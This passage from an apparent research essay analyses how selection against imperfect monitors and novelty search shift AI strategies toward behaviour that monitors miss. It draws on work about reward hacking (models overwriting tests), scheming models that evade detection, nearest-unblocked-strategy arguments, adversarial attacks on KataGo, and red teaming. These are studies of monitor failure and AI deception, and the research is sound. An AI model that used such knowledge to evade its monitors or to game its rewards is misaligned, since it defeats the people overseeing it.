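Other results are more encouraging. Quan and colleagues trained a reward-hacking detector six times, leaving out a different source each time. Its AUC rose on five of the six unseen sources, in one case from 0.745 to 0.984, and fell by 0.140 on the sixth. The average rose from 0.859 to 0.895. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a classifier did about as well on three of four risk topics left out of its training as it did with full training, but its accuracy dropped to 62.2% on the fourth, copyright violations.

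So a classifier can handle a new topic or source if it shares enough with the old ones, but it can fail when the form of the task changes. When Quan and colleagues trained the detector on multiple-choice answers, its AUC on free-form responses fell from 0.783 to 0.492, about the same as guessing. Training on free-form responses also made it worse on multiple choice. Coverage depends on distance as the classifier measures it, which need not match the distance in a search's behaviour descriptor.

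These studies support the premise that classifiers are less reliable on some kinds of unfamiliar input. None of them ran a novelty search, so they do not show how often one would produce such input.

### Monitors that check outcomes and limits

The classifiers in these studies are familiarity-based monitors: they classify behaviour by its resemblance to past cases. An outcome-based monitor checks what the behaviour did, or whether it stayed within a fixed limit. Examples are a cap on the money an agent can spend, a record of which files it changed, and a block on network access. If the cap is $100 and the agent has no other way to pay, the cap blocks an attempt to spend $500 whether it is part of a well-known fraud or a plan nobody has thought of.

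In the formula, a monitor of this kind has the same coverage in every cell, so coverage has zero covariance with search effort. The uncovered share is therefore 1 − mean(c) wherever the search goes. If enforcement is perfect, the uncovered share is zero for violations of that limit.

Piet and colleagues built a monitor that comes close to this. If a model's response looks harmful, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request. It then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests that the model normally refuses, and flags the prompt if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. The wording of the jailbreak should matter little, because the monitor tests the jailbreak's effect.

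This monitor's performance stayed constant over the ten months of data. Among machine-generated attacks that produced harmful output, it caught 51% of one type and 79% of the other, compared with 10% and 14% for the retrained detector. It did worse on the ordinary jailbreaks. With false alarms held at 1%, it missed 4.1% of those that worked, while the frozen detector missed 2.0% of all jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one missed 0.2%.

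Some of its parts still depend on familiarity, including the classifier that decides whether a response is harmful and the language model that separates the jailbreak from the request. Most of the machine-generated attacks that escaped did so because the language model failed to separate the two when the text was partly nonsense. A spending cap has no parts that depend on familiarity, but someone has to make sure it counts every payment.

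Users' reactions can also reveal an unforeseen outcome. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misaligned behaviour from users' responses. Developers do not have to list the failures beforehand, but a user has to react to them, so the method is likely to miss harm that users do not notice or that falls on someone else.

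Outcome-based monitors also have a gap, because they cover only the outcomes someone chose to check. The checker in the coin problem had this gap, and so does a spending cap, which will stop an unforeseen purchase but miss a leaked password.

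## What happens when detected strategies are removed

If engineers only log a monitor's flags, the flags don't affect which candidates the search keeps. Once a flag lowers a candidate's chance of being kept, the monitor becomes part of the selection rule, and the search tends to move toward violations that the monitor misses.

Developers let flags influence selection in several ways. *Steering RL Training* compares penalizing flagged outputs with leaving them out of the model's update in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned reward. Either way, undetected violations become more common relative to detected ones. A company also selects when it uses safety scores to choose which version of a model to release. But as Hochberg (2026) points out in *Fixed or just hidden?*, output filters and tighter isolation exert no selection on a model, because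 they don't change its weights. Training against a monitor can teach a model to avoid detection rather than avoid the behaviour, and OpenAI gives this risk as its reason for not changing the rewards of training samples that its misalignment monitors flag.

### The odds of being uncovered

In the earlier example with 1,000 cells, the reward-only search takes 5% of its samples from uncovered cells and the uniform search takes 70%. This calculation assumes that the same percentages hold among violations, the strategies that the monitor should flag. In each round, developers remove 90% of the violations in covered cells and 10% of those in uncovered cells. Since 10% of the covered violations and 90% of the uncovered ones remain, each round multiplies the odds that a violation is in an uncovered cell by 0.9/0.1, or 9.

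| Rounds of removal | Uncovered share, reward-only search | Uncovered share, uniform search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 70% |
| 1 | 32% | 95% |
| 2 | 81% | 99% |
| 3 | 97% | over 99% |

The reward-only search has no novelty reward, yet after two rounds its uncovered share is higher than the uniform search's was at the start. In general, if developers remove a fraction r of covered violations and a fraction s of uncovered ones, then after n rounds

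odds = starting odds × [(1 − s)/(1 − r)]ⁿ.

Improving a monitor only where it is already strong speeds up the shift toward unmonitored territory. If the monitor caught 99% of covered violations instead of 90%, each round would multiply the odds by 90.

The uncovered share of violations can rise even while the number of uncovered violations falls. Suppose the reward-only search starts with 950 covered violations and 50 uncovered ones. After three rounds, about 1 covered violation and 36 uncovered ones remain, so fewer escape the monitor than before. The number grows only if the search replaces the removed strategies with near copies of the survivors, which is roughly what evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning do. Refilling the population to 1,000 this way would produce about 975 uncovered violations.

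The compounding therefore depends on new candidates inheriting from earlier ones. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical case in which developers' training methods produce a misaligned model, one with goals they did not intend, 90% of the time. They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If they discard every model that fails and train a new one with a randomly chosen method, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, because out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. If they instead penalize failure during training, and a small change is enough to pass, the chance probably stays near 10%. This supports keeping some monitors out of selection, though a commenter noted that discarding and retraining helps less if the training methods tend to fail together.

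Novelty search also weakens inheritance. Its surviving lineages tend to make long jumps, so the offspring of an uncovered strategy may land in a covered cell. If offspring were equally likely to land anywhere, the uncovered share would return to 70% before each round of removal and rise to 95% after it, no matter how many rounds there were.

Removal favors uncovered violations but cannot create them, so it has no such effect if the search never produces one. If one violation in a million is uncovered at the start and each round multiplies the odds by nine, the uncovered share is only 0.07% after three rounds, and developers could reasonably conclude that the fix had worked. The share then reaches 35% after six rounds and 83% after seven. Hochberg predicts the same kind of delay in training. A novelty bonus supplies uncovered violations, and one that made them a thousand times more common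 at the start would bring the change forward by about three rounds.

The strong claim can be true when detected strategies are removed. Of two violations that are equal in novelty and reward, the one the monitor doesn't cover is nine times as likely to survive. But this holds only for behaviour the monitor ought to flag, and false alarms can push harmless behaviour the other way. For example, if developers discarded everything that Fomin's classifier flagged, they would lose 17.4% of the harmless office e-mails from an unfamiliar source but only 0.8% of those from a familiar one. Each round of removal would then multiply the odds that a remaining harmless e-mail came from the unfamiliar source by 0.826/0.992, or about 0.83.

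### Nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* considers a single capable AI whose programmers add a penalty meant to exclude its highest-ranked plan. The AI may then choose the most similar plan that does not trigger the penalty.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 units of utility from any outcome in which it does. It switches to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it plans research into a drug that is not on the list. They forbid it to administer psychoactive drugs by force, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then considers paying humans to do it, and then an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.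 The programmers block each plan, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

Blocking the plans that the AI in this story ranked highest leaves a similar plan at the top. This happens even though the AI has no hidden preference for drugging people, a point emphasized in an earlier wording of the article, preserved on LessWrong.

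The argument depends on three conditions. First, the AI must choose plans by a criterion that similar plans also satisfy, such as their consequences. Second, there must be too many similar plans for anyone to list. A designer can check every square in tic-tac-toe and confirm that none works almost like the centre, but nobody can check every chemical. Third, the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. A chess program does not need endless patches, even though chess is complicated, because the rules define a win exactly.

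One commenter objected that nobody sensible would build an AI to maximize something and then exclude bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the design is obviously hopeless. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was about whether advanced AI would maximize anything over a rich set of options. Developers have since come closer to this design than the commenter expected, by training language models on imperfect rewards and sometimes penalizing the faults they detect, although these models are far from perfect maximizers.

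The real drug market has gone through a similar sequence. *Genotoxic Potential of Metodesnitazene and Etodesnitazene*, a toxicology paper, describes how illicit suppliers responded to stricter controls by selling substances that differ only slightly from known drugs and that standard tests miss. The United Nations has counted 1,446 new psychoactive substances since 2008. Broader bans seem to have moved the market further. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* links bans on the whole class of fentanyl-like drugs in the United States and China to the appearance of opioids outside that class. The most common of these, the nitazenes, date from the late 1950s, so a replacement does not have to be newly invented.

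### Learning from patches

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested an alternative to adding patches one at a time, the approach developers have also used to try to repair Go programs. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that, and it breaks a red one. Armstrong proposed that the robot treat these patches as examples and work out what they have in common. The robot has to generalize anyway, because even the rule about white vases must apply in any room and any lighting.

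In Armstrong's harder case, an AI has been patched not to break vases, vacuum the cat, use bleach on paintings or obey people who are drunk. Armstrong asked whether it could infer from these patches that it should not imprison small children. He left open whether any number of patches would be enough, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

One commenter was hopeful because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest rule can be the wrong one. For example, if people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the rewards is that they depend on the button being pressed. According to the Arbital article, human values are too complicated for labelled examples to cover, and a word like "poisonous" seems simple only because people already have the concept.

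A rule learned from patches is in effect a classifier trained on past cases, so it should have the same strengths and weaknesses. Armstrong's method would probably make each patch cover more behaviour, as the robot's patch would cover all vases, but some behaviour would still not be covered.

### Small changes and large ones

Removing detected strategies affects a search differently from rewarding novelty. Suppose strategies lie on a line from 0 to 10, and a strategy at x earns a reward of 10 − x, so the reward is highest at 0. A monitor flags everything from 0 to 1, and developers remove what it flags. A reward-driven search will settle just past 1, where the reward is highest among the unflagged strategies. A novelty search with only the strategy at 0 in its archive will go to 10, the farthest point from 0, with or without the monitor.

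If the score is reward plus w times novelty, it equals

10 − x + wx.

When w is below 1, the search stays just past the monitor's limit. When w is above 1, it goes to the far end.

A strategy just past the monitor's detection limit resembles known cases, so a reviewer may recognize it, and extending the limit slightly will catch it. If the strategy is far past the limit, the reviewer may have no known case to compare it with. A search that rewards novelty and removes detected strategies produces these distant variants and keeps the violations among them that the monitor misses.

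Removing a detected strategy sometimes leads to a large change. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called EURISKO to design a fleet for a 1981 tournament of Traveller, a war game set in space. As Lenat (1983) recounts in *Nature of Heuristics III*, most entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with small weapons, and it won. The organizers then changed the rules to remove the oddities it had exploited. For example, they banned repairs, which left little use for a tiny ship that no opponent could hit.

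In 1982 EURISKO won again with a fleet in which most ships were very fast and had no armour. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the organizers told Lenat they would end the tournament if the program won a third time.

Whether the new fleet counts as near the old one depends on the behaviour descriptor. The two fleets were almost opposites in speed and armour, but neither had large weapons, even though the new rules had made these much cheaper. Both also followed a rule of thumb EURISKO had worked out in 1981, to choose designs that are nearly but not quite extreme.

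In a passage quoted in the comments on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Lenat writes that the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole let a damaged ship sink itself to keep the rest of the fleet agile. Lenat helped EURISKO find these strategies. He checked its results about every 12 hours of running time, discarded rules that looked wrong, and claimed about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win.

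### A simulation of alignment testing

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated a population of AI models that a safety test selects over many generations. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a value v, its real effect on the world, and a signal a, its effect on the test score. A belief is deceptive if v is negative and a is positive, meaning that it does harm but raises the test score. The correlation ρ between v and a measures how well the test tracks the beliefs' real effects.

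Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score F is the average signal of the activated beliefs, weighted by how strongly the questions activate them. The simulation then picks parents for the next generation with probability proportional to e^(βF), so the score matters more when β is larger. Eicher ran most settings 50 times.

Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

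1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

which is 25% when ρ is 0, about 10% when it is 0.8, and zero when it is 1. In the simplest version, where offspring copy their parents exactly, the final share averaged 34.7% at ρ = 0 and fell to zero at ρ = 1. Average test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 throughout, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have told a harmful population from a good one.

The share of deceptive beliefs rises from 25% to 34.7% in the same way as in the odds calculation. At ρ = 0 the test result is unrelated to harm, so half of the beliefs with a positive signal are harmful. Selection discards beliefs with a negative signal, whether or not they are harmful, so deceptive beliefs make up a larger share of those that remain.

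Eicher also drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, the final deceptive share was 31.8%. Eicher calls this troubling, but the two figures measure different things, because the final share also includes beliefs from the neutral cluster that have a slightly negative value and a positive signal.

Mutation replaced some inherited beliefs with random ones from the whole pool. Under strong selection (β = 15), it raised the average final score from 0.698 to 0.962. True value did not improve with the score. Among populations with mutation, it was −0.058 under weak selection and −0.083 under strong selection. This fits the odds calculation, in which random changes supply variants and the test determines which ones spread.

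In the last set of runs, the test could change. When evaluators only replaced questions to target common deceptive beliefs, average true value fell by 0.060. When they only became better at telling value from signal, the deceptive share fell by 0.044, but the score also fell by 0.101. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 0.087 and raised true value by 0.122 without a significant loss of score. Eicher compared each version only with the baseline, so it is unclear whether this result requires both changes and mutation.

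The simulation makes strong assumptions. Beliefs act independently, their effects add up, and all evaluators judge alike. No belief can change its signal in response to the test, and harm has no direct effect on survival. The simulation also defines no distance between beliefs, so it cannot compare small changes with large ones. It supports the claim that an imperfect test plus inheritance can increase undetected harm, but its percentages are not estimates for real models.

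*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) goes further and assumes that deceiving evaluators directly raises an AI's chance of reproducing, independently of its capability. In that model, selection increases both deception and capability, but this result follows almost immediately from the assumption.

### When removal does no harm

If a monitor catches the same proportion of violations in every cell, removing the detected strategies leaves the odds unchanged and creates no drift. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested something close to this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small language model on programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on by overwriting the tests. They simulated imperfect monitors by flipping some correct verdicts at random, so the errors had no pattern. Simulated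 monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Apparently, how evenly a monitor caught violations mattered more than its average accuracy.

Removal can also be safe with an uneven monitor if the removal generalizes to the whole class of bad strategies. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* works out how much generalization this takes. A scheming model hides its real aims. Suppose training has a 30% chance of producing an aligned model, a 60% chance of producing a detectable schemer and a 10% chance of producing an undetectable one. If removal eliminates detectable schemers and does nothing else, the chance of an aligned model rises to 75%, but the chance of an undetectable schemer also rises, to 25%.

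To keep that second figure at 10%, training has to raise the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers from 3:1 to 9:1. In general, the ratio must improve by a factor of at least

1 + P(detectable schemer)/P(aligned),

which is 3 in this case. The more common detectable scheming is, the more the training has to generalize. Developers could estimate the factor by training against some monitors and testing with others, but only if the monitors fail in different cases. They might also accept the trade without meeting the condition, since the total chance of a schemer falls from 70% to 25%. A commenter thought this reasonable for frequent failures that each do little damage.

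Even without generalization, removal does no lasting harm if good strategies earn more reward than the bad ones that remain. If 1,000 good strategies are added to the 950 covered and 50 uncovered violations, and all earn the same reward, then after three rounds 97% of violations are uncovered, but violations make up less than 4% of the population. The uncovered violations gradually die out because they lose 10% each round and good strategies lose none. If strategies reproduce in proportion to reward, uncovered violations can spread only if they earn more than about 1.11 (1/0.9) times as much as good strategies.

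In the programming experiment with the simulated 90% monitor, an honest attempt had a higher expected reward than cheating (about 1.25 versus 0.8), even though the model solved only about 35% of the problems. Wong and colleagues also found that including easier problems reduced cheating, with or without a monitor.

Hochberg reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which an AI does not always know whether a task is possible. Penalizing detected cheating makes the AI return to honest work on tasks it is confident it can solve. In one example, honest work has the highest expected reward when the AI puts the chance that the task is impossible below 8%. Above that, undetected cheating has a higher expected reward. Developers can avoid the problem by repairing the flawed test so that cheating gets no reward, whether or not anyone detects it.

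Hochberg also reanalysed published training runs in which language models earned reward for passing a visible programming test. The training penalized apparent deception, as detected by a classifier applied to the models' internal activations. Without the penalty, 21 of 29 runs produced a model that scored more than 30 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the full set of tests. At the strongest penalty, 13 of 90 runs did. These counts come from test results, so the classifier's misses cannot explain the fall, although a model that failed both the visible test and the full set would also have shown no gap.

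## Evidence from competitive games

Games are convenient for testing these arguments because a program can play huge numbers of them and the result shows when a defence has failed.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes an early example of competition producing new strategies without a novelty reward. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 while no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The players got no reward for exploring or touching the objects, but they still went through as many as six strategies, each of which pressured the other team to adapt. Hiders built shelters out of boxes, seekers used ramps to get in, and hiders learned to keep the ramps away from the seekers. Later, seekers rode on top of boxes to reach the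 shelters.

OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that the researchers had not known the simulation allowed some of these strategies, and that players quite often exploit a physics engine in unintended ways. The researchers also trained players without an opponent and rewarded them for reaching rarely visited states, which is close to a novelty reward. These players moved objects around with no obvious purpose. Their use of the objects became less meaningful as the researchers included more detail in the description of a state.

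### Self-play and its blind spots

The hide-and-seek players learned by *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. KataGo, a free Go program stronger than the best human players, also learned this way. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

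KataGo's neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how likely each player is to win. Before each move, the program uses the network to search possible continuations. Each *visit* follows a line of play to a position the search has not yet considered and evaluates it, so a program that plays with 4,096 visits examines roughly that many positions before it moves. Training adjusts the network so that its suggested moves match the ones the search rated best and its estimates of who will win match the results of the games.

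Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a network that trains by playing a copy of itself learns only from those that come up in its games. Those positions depend on which moves the network already rates highly. If it wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe, neither copy will attack such a group or lose a game by relying on one, so the error can persist.

There were reasons to expect few serious errors of this kind. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that self-play tends to find and repair easily discovered weaknesses, and that idealized versions of it converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit. Self-play can fail to converge in games like rock-paper-scissors, where the options beat one another in a cycle. But earlier researchers had argued that games like Go have fewer such cycles as players become more skilled.

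### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It started from random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. As it improved, it played against later versions of KataGo and versions that searched more.

The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early. Under the rules KataGo was using, the game ends when both players pass, and stray stones left in a player's territory can cost that player the points for it. The attacker won 99.9% of games, though only against a version of KataGo that did no search. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

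A new attacker trained against the defended version of KataGo found a completely different exploit. It let KataGo surround one of its groups with a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the inner group first. But it usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

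This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing with 4,096 visits, which Wang and colleagues consider much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. It beat KataGo by reaching positions that KataGo misjudged, but it had no general skill at Go and lost to human amateurs.

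The cyclic attack worked with or without the rule against passing, so the rule did not create the weakness. Finding it took about 2,223 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about 20 for the passing trick. Blocking the passing trick led the researchers to search longer, and the longer search found a more powerful exploit. The second attacker also started from random weights, so its training did not favor strategies close to the first exploit, whereas a nearest unblocked strategy would be close to it.

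Other programs trained by self-play had the same weakness. The attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained against either. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

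Ordinary matches between strong programs may therefore reveal little about their weaknesses. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for a card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each played an opponent trained to exploit it. The size of the gap is uncertain because the experiment trained only one such opponent per agent.

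### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded to the cyclic attack in December 2022 by starting some self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions taken from the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others.

Networks trained on the extra positions stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then continued training (*fine-tuned*) the attacker against a defended network. Its win rate rose from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the defence's compute and with only a slight change in strategy. The developer added positions from the newer attacks, which lowered one attacker's win rate from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, but Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned another attacker that beat the updated network too.

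The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new KataGo. With 256 visits, each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training against, and it generally beat the earlier attackers too. But the ninth attacker, which KataGo had not trained against, won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. Training that attacker took 26% as much compute as training the final KataGo.

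A defender might do well against one series of attackers because it has learned their particular tactics. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. The new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, after using less than 5% of the defender's compute.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a transformer instead of the convolutional network used in KataGo. Convolutions process a board by combining nearby points, so KataGo might have learned a local rule for judging groups that failed on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly. They estimated that the new program reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536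 visits. Including the training it had inherited, the fine-tuned attacker had used more than four times as much compute as its opponent, but its success still shows that the weakness can occur without convolutions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing a single opponent with identical reasoning may discourage exploration.

The defences achieved more than the headline win rates suggest. Some attacks that worked well against a moderate amount of search almost disappeared when KataGo searched more:

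| Attacker | Defence | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cyclic attacker | Extra positions, May 2024 network | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Ninth attacker in the arms race | Nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Fresh attacker | Nine rounds | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |
| Attacker restarted from the original cyclic one | Nine rounds | 91% at 512 visits | 5% at 4,096 visits |

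The fresh attacker exposed a real failure, since Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, well below 512. But it provides weaker evidence than the ninth attacker does that the defended program has no safe setting. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether more training would have helped the fresh attacker. The original attacker had made little progress for hundreds of days of computing before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

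Blocking a known attack took much less computing than finding the next one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 days of computing and training the defenders took 282. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, but this would require ways to produce varied attackers with less computing.

### How new the new attacks were

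Of the 15 attackers that Tseng and colleagues describe training, 14 used some form of the cyclic attack. Thirteen of the 15 had started from an attacker that already used it, so they probably inherited it. Training changed the details. Some attackers built a large group inside the ring and others a small one. Two in the arms race relied on repeatedly capturing single stones inside the ring, and the last attacker in the arms race settled on a small diamond shape.

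A person who knew how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn to counter each variant separately. A human reviewer would therefore probably put all the variants in one cell of a behaviour space, even though KataGo's errors suggest that it treated them as quite different. A novelty search that used human categories to describe behaviour would give little reward for switching from one variant to another, even when the switch defeated the defence.

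The two remaining attackers started from a checkpoint, a copy of the original attacker saved before it discovered rings. One of them, the fresh attacker from the arms-race test, relearned the cyclic attack in a more complicated form that left many of its own stones open to capture.

The other attacker found a new kind of exploit, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a line of play that relies on capturing one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. After the developer added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the attacker won none of 200 games against a later network.

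The evidence that restarting from an earlier point makes a search more original is limited to one success in two attempts. The two attackers also faced different opponents, and neither attack worked well when KataGo searched more. According to Tseng and colleagues, the outcome of such training depends heavily on where it starts, the order of opponents and chance.

Human players could only partly copy the gift attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes an expert who used it to beat KataGo at one visit but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. The same expert needed more than 20 tries to reproduce one of the later cyclic attacks and three to reproduce another that made an especially large ring.

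While training the gift attacker, the researchers also found a loophole in their set-up. Games stopped after 900 moves, and the program then scored the unfinished board. The attacker learned to prolong games until they reached this limit, which slowed training and might have let it win games it would have lost if play had continued. Counting these games as losses reduced their share from 59% to 22%, and scoring them as worse than any ordinary loss reduced it to zero. This penalty worked because it applied to every game that reached the limit, however the attacker had got there.

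These attackers were rewarded only for winning, so training did not push them away from the cyclic attack while it still worked. A novelty search whose archive already held many examples of that attack might have moved on to other exploits sooner, but it might also have explored new ways of losing.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Neural networks for Go still had trouble with the kind of position that the cyclic attack creates. KataGo's *Extra Networks* download page warned in April 2025 that such networks are relatively weak when very large groups are at stake and in races between groups trying to capture each other.

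*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) returned to transformers, combining them with convolutional layers in a network trained on games between strong human players. On positions from 24 recorded games of the cyclic attack, the estimated probability that the attack would succeed fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, a recorded attacker cannot adapt, and the earlier defences also worked well until someone trained a new attacker against them.

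In May 2026, KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announced experimental support for training transformers, and KataGo has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that they give much stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often. That is good evidence of better play, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also played well and still lost to a cyclic attack. Testing whether the new networks are more robust would require training attackers against them.

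### A player is not a monitor

KataGo's estimate of who is winning is the part of it that most resembles a monitor. The estimate should show when a position is dangerous, but it failed to do so for a class of positions that rarely came up in training. The classifiers that did badly on unfamiliar kinds of input failed in a similar way.

But KataGo also had to act on its estimates in time to affect the game. A monitor that reviewed each game after it ended would have caught all of these failures from the score. Detection after the event may be enough for an AI system whose mistakes developers can reverse. The Go results are more relevant to a monitor that has to stop an action before it does damage.

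The attackers' reward also differed from a novelty score, which does not by itself favour strategies that exploit blind spots. An attacker that played ordinary Go against KataGo would lose, so nearly the only way to earn reward was to find positions that KataGo misjudged. Training therefore favoured attackers that reached these positions, much as removing detected strategies favours violations that a monitor misses.

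The Go experiments show that a very capable system can have large uncovered regions, and that a search driven by reward alone can find them. They support the weak claim only indirectly, because the attackers were not seeking novelty, and they do not test the middle claim.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses quality-diversity search to find many different situations in which a game-playing agent fails, without training an attacker. This comes closer to the evidence needed, but MADRID also looks for failures on purpose. Testing whether optimizing for novelty itself causes drift toward unmonitored territory requires comparing players that differ only in whether they were selected for winning or for novelty.

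### Selecting for novelty in a chase

Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, compared selection for success with selection for novelty in a simulated chase. A predator robot had 100 seconds to touch a prey robot in a small square arena. Each robot had a small neural network, and the networks evolved in two populations of 200. One version selected only for success in both populations, another selected only for novelty, and a third gave robots credit for novelty only if their success was above the population's median.

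The behaviour descriptor had four features: how long the chase lasted, the average distance between the robots, the robot's average speed, and its average distance from the nearest wall. Gomes and colleagues divided each feature into five levels, which gave 625 regions, and measured how evenly each run's visits were spread over the regions that any method had reached. They then repeated the measurement for only the regions that contained reasonably good strategies.

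The table gives averages over 30 runs, with the predator's figure first and the prey's second. Higher numbers mean a more even spread or more success against the best opponents from all the runs.

| Selection | Spread over all regions | Spread over high-scoring regions | Best success score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.42, 0.37 | 0.49, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.50 |
| Novelty only | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.87, 0.37 |
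| Novelty, if above median success | 0.59, 0.53 | 0.70, 0.59 | 0.91, 0.48 |

Selecting for novelty alone produced the widest exploration, but Gomes and colleagues conclude that it put too much effort into weak play. The loss in performance was largest for the best prey, which had a success score of 0.37 compared with 0.50. The mixed method explored nearly as widely, and its best robots did about as well as those selected for success.

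When selection depended only on success, predators in 23 of 30 runs converged on the same general strategy of driving around at full speed and chasing the prey on sight. Two other strategies worked about as well: waiting by a wall for the prey to pass, and turning on the spot to face the prey while backing slowly away. Only one of the 30 success-driven runs explored these, while methods that rewarded novelty could find them consistently. A monitor built from the success-driven runs would have had many examples of fast chases and very few of ambushes.

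With such a monitor, a search for novelty would probably put more of its effort outside the monitor's coverage than a search for success would, as the middle claim predicts. This is an inference, because the experiment had no monitor. Gomes and colleagues also used the same four features to reward novelty and to measure exploration, so a wider spread on those features is unsurprising. A monitor that checked other features might have found no difference.

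Many of the strategies that pure novelty search tried would have posed little threat because they did not work. The mixed method is more worrying for a monitor because it discards the failures and searches across strategies that are both unfamiliar and effective.

Strong opponents can have a similar effect without any change to the novelty score. In another version of the experiment, Gomes and colleagues selected the prey for novelty and the predators for success. Compared with the version that selected both sides for novelty, the prey's spread over high-scoring regions rose from 0.60 to 0.70, and their best success score rose from 0.37 to 0.46. This may be because some behaviours, such as surviving a long chase, are easy against a poor predator but require skill against a good one, so a search rewarded only for novelty can become more capable when its opponents do.

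## Evidence from automated red teaming

Automated red teaming comes closest to a direct test of the claim, because researchers can train the same attacker with and without a novelty reward and compare what each version finds. The attacker is a language model that writes test cases, which are prompts meant to get a harmful response from a target model. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, scores each response, and the attacker learns from the scores.

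In automated red teaming, the target's safety training acts as a monitor, which the simulated chase lacked. This training should make the target refuse, so a test case that gets a harmful response has found a gap in the training. If the judge correctly identifies harmful responses, the attacker's success rate estimates the share of its test cases that fall in such gaps.

### Curiosity-driven red teaming

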